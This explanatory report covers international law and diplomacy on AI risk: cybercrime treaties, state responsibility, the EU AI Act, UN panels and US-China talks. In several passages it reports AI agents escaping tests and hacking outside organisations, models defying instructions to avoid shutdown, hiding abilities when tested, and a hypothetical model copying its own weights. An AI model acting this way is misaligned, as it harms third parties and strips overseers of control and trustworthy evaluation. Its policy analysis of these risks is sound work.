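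Until the UN convention takes effect, the main treaty on cybercrime is the Budapest Convention of 2001, which the United States has joined. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

Both treaties cover a person who orders an AI agent to break into a bank, because the offence is intentionally accessing a computer system without the right to do so, whatever the tool. But if the agent breaks in on its own while doing a legitimate job, a prosecutor has to find a person who intended the access. Countries can narrow the offence further. Azerbaijan, for example, has reserved the right to punish illegal access only where the offender got past security measures to obtain data or had some other dishonest purpose.

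The UN convention also provides for companies to be held liable, but only for taking part in the same intentional offences. A company that carelessly released an AI agent would not clearly have committed one.

### Who answers for an agent that nobody instructed?

Suppose a company in one country runs an AI agent for a harmless purpose, and the agent disables a hospital's computers in another country, though nobody told it to. The injured country has three ways to hold someone responsible, and each has difficulties.

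It could first try to treat the attack as the act of the company's home state. The rules for doing so come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, which are not a treaty, though courts treat many of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own officials and agencies, even when they exceed their orders, and of people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for conduct that it later adopts as its own. A private company's conduct does not become the state's merely because the company has its headquarters or servers there, so this first argument fails in the hospital case.

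States negotiating over autonomous weapons have agreed that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). This principle does not specify which person or government is accountable instead, and it does not apply to civilian software.

The second route is to pursue the people involved. Whether a state must have intended a wrong depends on the international obligation it broke, but a criminal prosecution would probably fail for lack of intent. That leaves a negligence claim, for which the hospital would have to find a court willing to hear the case and then show that the company owed it a duty of care, took fewer precautions than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the damage. Courts have little precedent on what counts as reasonable containment of an AI agent.

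Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

The third route is to hold the state responsible for harm it should have prevented. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in its waters. Britain had not proved who laid the mines, but the court found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to injure another state. Lawyers call the resulting duty "due diligence". It requires the state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, but not to guarantee that none will occur.

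When an AI agent carries out an attack, a government's duty depends largely on what it knew or should have known. Before the summer of 2026, a government could plausibly have said it had no reason to expect such an attack. That is harder to say now that companies have disclosed several. The duty is strongest while an attack is still under way and the injured country has asked for help, because the government then knows exactly what to stop.

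Even so, states have never agreed what reasonable care over an AI company involves, whether that is a licence, a test before release or only a point of contact. They also disagree about whether due diligence is a legal obligation in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts listed a version of it in 2015 as a voluntary norm. If the company is in one country and its servers are in another, each government can argue that the other was better placed to act.

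Governments have agreed to strict liability for satellites, but no treaty does this for AI. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, deals with AI by name. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Parties to the convention must ensure that public authorities' use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. They must also identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, give people a remedy when a system violates their rights, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

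These duties concern effects on people, regardless of intent. The convention could therefore apply to a system that harms people without being told to, for instance by wrongly cutting off their benefits. It does not mention loss of control.

The Council of Europe's AI convention sets looser duties for private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. Each party may apply the convention's principles to companies directly or address the risks from companies by other suitable means. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Norway chose to apply the principles directly, that Ukraine chose other means, and that the EU will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act.

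The convention's exemptions are broad. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use are also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If an agent under test could escape its test environment and expose patients' medical records, the developer's government might not be able to rely on the research exemption.

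The convention does not bind anyone yet. It has 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China, and only the EU has ratified it, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

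### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act is already in force. It binds companies directly in all 27 member states, including foreign companies that sell there, but excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble borrows the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control. The preamble creates no duties itself, but courts use it to interpret the Act's binding articles.

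Article 53 requires the developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on their models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that try to make it fail or misbehave;
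- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

These duties have applied since August 2025, with a transition period for older models. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Publishing a model openly does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes.

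The Act does not spell out what an adequate risk assessment looks like, but the code of practice does. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always examine: loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and may continue developing, selling or using a model only if the risk stays within that limit. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days, including one in which the model copies out its own weights.

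No summit text is this specific about loss of control. But the code is voluntary, and companies set the acceptable level of risk themselves, subject to the Commission's review. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48. A company that does not sign still has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

### Does the Act reach testing before release?

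In late August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, including whether they run models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, October 2026).

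The companies' best defence is Article 2(8). As Apollo Research quotes it, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping from tests. He thought it would be "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an agent had entered service by escaping.

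A Commission official answered, also through Euronews, that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison shows the weakness of this position, since nobody would wait for a leak before regulating a virus laboratory. On the official's reading, the Commission could penalise an escape but could not use the Act to require the precautions that would have prevented it.

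Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) says that the article's duty to assess and reduce risk covers a model's whole life, including development before release. The legal research service Lexis+ reports that the Commission's own guidance accepts that some duties relate to the development stage, including documenting tests and reducing sources of systemic risk. So if a company later sells a model in Europe, the Commission can ask how carefully the company tested it beforehand, despite the exemption in Article 2(8).

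A model that never reaches the market is harder to bring under the Act. Pistillo argues that a company puts an AI *system* into service when it first makes the system available for its own use in the EU. Internal use would then fall under the Act, but earlier research and testing would not. For general-purpose *models*, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, so it is less clear whether internal use is covered. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that a company uses purely internally, unless they are models with systemic risk.

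The outcome may therefore depend on which model escaped, whether the company was still testing it or already using it for its own work, and whether a version of it later went on sale in Europe. The companies know these facts best. The wording favours the companies if they only ever tested the model, and the Commission if they later sold it.

People who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December 2026, though the decision could come in January instead. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is closer to the argument from Article 55 than to the comparison with a virus. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

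## What has the United Nations agreed about AI risks?

Unlike the weapons treaties, the UN's recent decisions on AI create no legal duties, but they represent the views of nearly every government. Since 2024 the General Assembly has called on its 193 members to promote safe AI and human oversight, and has warned in general terms about malicious use. None of its resolutions on civilian AI mentions that people could lose control of an AI system. The UN's most complete account of that danger is a July 2026 report by scientists the Assembly appointed, and its findings do not bind any government.

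### Oversight without a definition

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, drafted by the United States, without a vote on 21 March 2024. Most of it concerns using AI against problems such as poverty, hunger and disease, as SAPO 24's *ONU aprova primeira resolução para Inteligência Artificial mais segura e fiável* reported. Its preamble covers misuse, warning of improper or malicious design and use of AI systems. It also calls for human oversight, giving the example of a person reviewing an automated decision, but does not address systems that evade their reviewers. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries gain access to AI. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, 140 countries backed it.

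In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, a wider agreement on digital technology, governments recognised the need "to identify and mitigate risks and to ensure human oversight of technology" (quoted in Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The Compact does not specify whether human oversight is a duty on people or a property that the system must have.

Governments also decided in the Compact to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. They negotiated the details for much of 2025, and the UN General Assembly adopted them on 26 August, again without a vote, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".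 The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its topics include "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight" of AI systems. The resolution does not mention misuse or loss of control.

This vagueness suited governments with different aims, because they did not have to agree on what human oversight should prevent. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Iraq, speaking for the developing countries' Group of 77 and China, stressed fair access and capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

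The United States let the resolution pass but voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay the only other country against. Russia, China and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour. AP (2026) quotes an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, calling the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence".

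### Civilian AI only

The 2025 resolution limits everything the Panel and the Dialogue do to "the non-military domain". An early draft in the UN General Assembly had described only the Compact's commitments as non-military. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the third revision, in June 2025, applied the limit to the resolution itself.

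The limit excludes much of the misuse that states might commit. The Scientific Panel interprets it as excluding even malicious use of chemical and biological technology when the military is involved. The Panel may therefore study how a terrorist could use a chatbot for help with a pathogen, but not how an army could do so.

The limit also restricts work on loss of control. The Panel can examine whether a company's model resists shutdown in a laboratory, but it cannot report on how the same model behaves inside a military command system, where a failure might kill far more people.

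The UN General Assembly deals with military AI separately. In its *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), members affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of such systems. Other talks deal with autonomous weapons. In practice, civilian and military AI are difficult to keep apart. UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Dialogue's opening session that chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield.

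### What the Scientific Panel told governments

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In the United Nations (2026) press release, the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The report covers both possibilities, along with jobs, languages, human rights and the environment.

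Much of the misuse the Scientific Panel reports has already happened. Criminals have used AI systems to help carry out cyberattacks. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images online, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. The panel also warns that advanced systems may let novices do harm in fields from fraud to biotechnology. In cybersecurity, AI systems that find software flaws can help defenders repair them but can also help attackers exploit them. One frontier model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash other people's machines.

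The Panel is less certain about biological and chemical weapons. Studies show that AI is gradually lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and use engineered biological agents, but the Panel reports that scientists cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the size of this risk. Governments have nonetheless agreed more readily to act on this form of misuse than on any other.

The scientists write that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". They report growing evidence that AI agents already violate instructions, and say the risk of losing control increases significantly as people give systems more freedom to act. Current safeguards do not reliably detect a system that hides its abilities or behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

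The report gives no probability for either a misuse catastrophe or a loss of control. Its firmest statements on control are about what engineers cannot yet do, which is easier to establish than the chance of a disaster. Some of the evidence comes from laboratories, where models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The report draws repeatedly on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chaired, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it may appear.

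The Panel's findings have some diplomatic value because its members include two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian. The members present the report as a "broad consensus", although none had to endorse every point and none speaks for a government. A delegate who doubts that controlling AI systems is a real problem now has to disagree with a body that their own government probably voted to appoint.

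The Panel also reports that nobody has yet turned "robust human oversight" into a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when people should step in and whether they can reverse what a system has done. Adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the result. The Panel suggests assigning people to tasks where uncertainty is high or where nobody can yet check the answer automatically.

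*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The Panel's first full report is due in 2027. The Panel has so far announced shorter briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. None is specifically about loss of control or weapons, although the Panel may add more.

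### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis from EJIL: Talk!, gives higher figures of 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

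The 2025 resolution provides only for a summary by the two co-chairs, and governments did not negotiate a declaration. In 2026 the co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They identified four "areas of emerging convergence". The first was that AI holds promise but has wide-ranging effects on society, and the second was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Because the co-chairs alone were responsible for the summary, it did not commit any government, and governments did not have to block wording they disliked.

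In the six months before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. ITU is the UN agency for digital technologies and helped run the Dialogue.

This is useful evidence of a difference in priorities, but it has limits. People and organisations chose whether to write in. Most UN members are developing countries, so a ranking by governments will reflect what those countries lack more than what the few leading AI powers want. Putting capacity first does not mean dismissing safety, because a government without experts or computing power cannot test a model for either kind of risk. "Safety" can cover anything from deepfakes of children to a system that resists shutdown,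 so the result does not show which danger the other groups had in mind.

Some speakers focused on the people who use AI. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, called AI a tool that could serve coercion and propaganda "in the bad hands", according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. He also asked for "safety by design", a requirement for AI systems themselves, according to the official press release. Campaign groups proposed bans that would mostly restrict what people may do with AI. The bans would cover mass surveillance, social scoring, AI that uses lethal force and AI that increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

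An EJIL: Talk! analysis of the delegations' statements found little common ground. Participants often called for coordination but said very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights, while the Group of 77 and China did not. Access to AI for every country seemed the theme most likely to produce commitments.

The Dialogue may have achieved more than its summary suggests. Some participants in a later discussion at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Tanner and colleagues that the Panel's report had extended the UN's work beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the talks abstract and were unsure what would come next.

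### The Security Council debates

The Security Council has held its own discussions of AI since July 2023. At the first meeting, Guterres warned about terrorists, criminals and states using AI maliciously. Britain, which chaired the meeting, warned that AI could help governments and non-state actors obtain weapons of mass destruction. China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse" (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all and preferred to leave it to specialist bodies.

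By 2026 the main objection to a UN role came from the United States. The Biden administration had convened a Security Council meeting on AI in December 2024, but at the next debate, in September 2025, the Trump administration rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

France called a high-level meeting on 23 September 2026 and invited experts and company leaders to address it. Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, warned of biological weapons and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would largely repeat the Biological Weapons Convention.

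The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Council how OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked his company. He said Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools were more restricted. Companies' limits against misuse had apparently made the American tools less useful against an AI system acting on its own.

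The five permanent members, each of which can veto a Council resolution, took different positions:

| Member | On the danger | On the UN's role |
|---|---|---|
| France | Capabilities must not outrun people's ability to understand and control the risks | Draw up common rules within the UN |
| Britain | Governments need safe AI, open companies and better protection against accidents | Will make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 |
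| Russia | Reducing risk starts with human control over how AI functions | Each state decides its own controls; talks between governments, by consensus |
| China | Monopolies and incompatible standards endanger security; companies must counter misinformation and hate speech | Closer cooperation on regulation and emergencies |
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause development | Share best practices; no global governance |

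According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, France and Russia both asked for human control, but Russia wants each country to decide what that requires. If an AI agent crossed a border, the country it entered would have no agreed rule to appeal to. China asked for emergency cooperation and complained about American dominance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said AI should not become a "rich people's game", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

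The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that you "cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Indian Express. That is a reasonable argument for building expertise before making rules, but the Panel's scientists warn in their report that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act. The scientists do not say which rules governments should adopt in the meantime.

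### The vote of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft's title refers to support for the Panel and the Dialogue, according to the Russian site 72news.ru. Nakanune reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and that Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those voting in favour.

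The draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing nations, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). It also supports human rights throughout an AI system's life and excludes military uses. The published descriptions, most of which come from Russia's mission to the UN, mention neither misuse nor loss of control. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, says the Western opposition was clearest on technology sharing and attributes it to a wish to delay decisions, but the opponents may have had other reasons.

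The full Assembly is due to vote on the text in December 2026. If it passes, it will only be a recommendation. The committee vote shows how much agreement has weakened since August 2025, when the Assembly adopted the resolution creating the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote. In November, governments disagreed about who should share the technology and under whose influence, and a common view of AI risk would do little to resolve those disagreements.

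### What the UN can do with an ambiguous text

Members that understand a danger differently can still agree on a vague text to create an institution. "Robust human oversight" was clear enough for the Assembly to set up a panel and arrange meetings, but it would be a poor basis for checking whether a government had kept a promise. One government might appoint an official to approve an AI system's decisions, another might require tests showing that the system shuts down on command, and both could say they had complied.

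Few UN officials expect a treaty on AI risks soon. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then the General Assembly's president, said in July 2026 that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. The Security Council could impose duties on every state, as it did on weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540, but the American position makes a veto likely.

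Technical standards are a more practical approach. ITU adopted one for benchmarking general-purpose models in March 2025, and in July 2026 it launched a group on verifying the identity of AI agents. If investigators could trace an agent to its operator, they could begin to find out whether someone had ordered an attack or the agent had acted on its own. But as Stokel-Walker notes, whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, and a Chinese state-backed institute leads ITU's work on evaluation.

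Governments could also agree on what to report. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted fast and accurate reporting. A definition based on damage would let a country report a break-in before anyone knew whether a person had intended it. Governments could adopt that definition without first agreeing on whether AI systems or their users are the greater danger.

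The next opportunity is the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, which the Geneva co-chairs did not have to do. Those talks will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Members may also decide during that session whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

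## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, so for those systems an agreement between the two governments could matter more than one among 193. The United States and China began official talks on AI in 2024. Since then they have jointly endorsed one specific limit on the use of AI, which concerns nuclear weapons, and have agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. China says the two presidents also agreed to prevent misuse together. The US Treasury secretary says they agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither promise appears in a text that both governments have published.

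### Geneva, May 2024

According to Fudan University in Shanghai, the official contacts began at a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Fudan describes their discussions of AI risks and global governance as in-depth, but the two governments issued separate statements afterwards, each with a complaint about the other.

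Biden's officials called the talks "candid and constructive". They said they had explained the American approach to AI safety and raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). Before the talks, they had told reporters that American controls on technology exports were not up for negotiation. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI and had called for the UN to lead on governing the technology.

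The choice of delegates may have added to the difficulty. Two technology specialists, from the White House and the State Department, led the American side, while a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side, which suggests Beijing saw the meeting largely as part of its wider relationship with Washington. Neither government's statement specifically addressed AI systems that escape human control, and the two governments held no second round while Biden was in office.

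### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two presidents had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and had called for prudence in developing military AI.

The commitment places a duty on people, since it requires leaders to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. It also gives some protection against harmful behaviour by an AI system, because a model that has no power to launch a missile can't launch one by mistake, however it tends to behave. The commitment required little change from the United States, whose published nuclear policy had contained a similar rule since 2022.

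The wording covers only the final decision, so either military may still use AI to interpret radar data, estimate whether an attack is under way or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to react to a false warning would still make the decision, but might have little to base it on except the system's output. The statement also included no way to check compliance.

### From Beijing to Washington

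When President Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Xi named AI as one of the subjects on which the two countries could work together, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases (Fortune, 2025).

Official talks on AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. The ministry's spokesman talked about promoting AI development and improving governance, but mentioned no particular danger.

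The planning became more specific in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the administration's work on China, pressed Chinese officials in meetings for a channel to discuss AI incidents.

Trump seemed less interested in new measures. Hours before he met Xi on 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the US Department of Justice. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, quotes the post alongside China's account of the talks. Prosecution works mainly against misuse, because it requires a person to charge.

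In public remarks that day, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". His remarks did not support Trump's description of the Chinese position. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* described the ceremony as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

### The September documents compared

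Three texts record the talks in Washington. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), a readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mostly reports what Xi told Trump. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September. A day later, Xinhua published China's list of agreed outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The list is the proper counterpart to the fact sheet because both are presented as records of what the two sides agreed.

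| Subject | Xi's remarks in China's readout | White House fact sheet | China's list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | AI | "Super intelligence", by agreement of both leaders | AI |
| Dialogue | The two sides "can continue" it | Established, to exchange views on risks and benefits | Same purpose |
| Next session | No date | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Not mentioned | Agreed | Agreed |
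| Misuse | "Jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Human control | "AI must be kept under human control" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The American and Chinese lists describe the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words, so officials almost certainly negotiated those two sentences together. Those sentences are the only agreement on AI that both sides confirmed. Neither list contains a promise to test models, restrict them or share information about them.

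The passage on misuse and human control comes from Xi's remarks. According to the Chinese readout, Trump replied that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation. Even in this version, Trump did not repeat either of Xi's points.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further two days later. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports him as saying that the two heads of state had *agreed* to prevent misuse and abuse jointly. They may well have, since no government favours misuse. But China left the agreement out of its own list of eight results, even though the list included items as minor as the loan of two giant pandas. This suggests that the two sides did not both regard the agreement as a formal result.

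The two governments did not agree on what to call the technology. After the White House announced that the leaders would say "super intelligence", Beijing replied that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* points out that this neither confirmed nor denied the American claim. China kept writing "AI", including in the name of the dialogue. The disagreement has had no practical effect so far, but it is a reason to be cautious when one side announces what both have agreed.

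### Does "incident" include an AI system acting without orders?

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. This was still unclear in mid-November, and public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

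Two reported details suggest what the Americans have in mind. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit they proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. That test depends on how serious the event is, not on who caused it, so it could cover an AI agent acting alone. EconoTimes also reports that Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. A government would be unlikely to warn its rival about an attack it had launched deliberately, so such warnings make most sense when a model has done something the government did not order, or when criminals have got hold of it.

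The most likely reading is therefore that "incident" includes an AI system acting without orders, if the consequences are serious enough. This is an inference from American remarks, and China has not publicly confirmed it.

Some journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent because it dealt with acts that nobody had ordered. It required each country to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The published US–China texts on AI promise a means of communication but do not require either country to use it. They are also less specific than the Paris declaration of 9 November, which refers to "AI control incidents".

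A high threshold would leave out some of the most informative cases. Suppose a model in an American laboratory copied its own weights to another server and staff deleted the copy within the hour. The incident would have harmed nobody outside the laboratory, and it would probably not count as a threat to China's national security. But Chinese developers might need to know about it if they trained their own models in a similar way. The US government might not know about it either, unless the company had told it.

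Suppose instead that an American company's AI agent disabled computers at a Chinese ministry. China would first want to know whether the US government had ordered an attack. The US government could use the channel to answer quickly, and perhaps to help stop the agent. But a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it, so the US would need to support its denial with evidence, such as the company's records of what the agent had done. China would also have to accept the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary.

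Crisis communication between the two armed forces may improve separately. China's list of outcomes says they will conclude a memorandum on it as soon as possible, but does not connect the memorandum with AI.

### What Bessent added in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) quotes him saying the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

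An exchange of testing practice could help with both kinds of risk. Officials could compare how they test whether a model will help someone make a pathogen and whether it tries to avoid being shut down. Shutdown tests may be easier to compare, because describing one need not reveal how to build a more capable model. Tests of offensive hacking are more sensitive, because the tasks may reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use. But Bessent was describing what he expected to happen, and the September texts do not mention testing.

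Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to coordinate against "safety risks" from AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". It has no separate phrase about misuse this time, but that may mean little because the usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security and can include deliberate attacks. The presidents' meeting with Vladimir Putin the same day produced a three-way declaration on peace. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that the declaration promised dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The article does not mention any renewal of the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear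 weapons.

The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said more narrowly that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) gives the longest version of his remarks.

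These versions differ in scope. Taken literally, the first covers every military decision an AI system makes, including which way a drone turns. The last covers only the launch of a major operation, and would allow an AI system to select targets by itself once a commander had started the attack. The word "involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who studies the evidence and may refuse, or one who presses a button to approve a recommendation without having time to read it.

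Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US broadcaster VOA that China's armed forces want AI partly to make decisions faster than an enemy. He argued that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He supported the principle but said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

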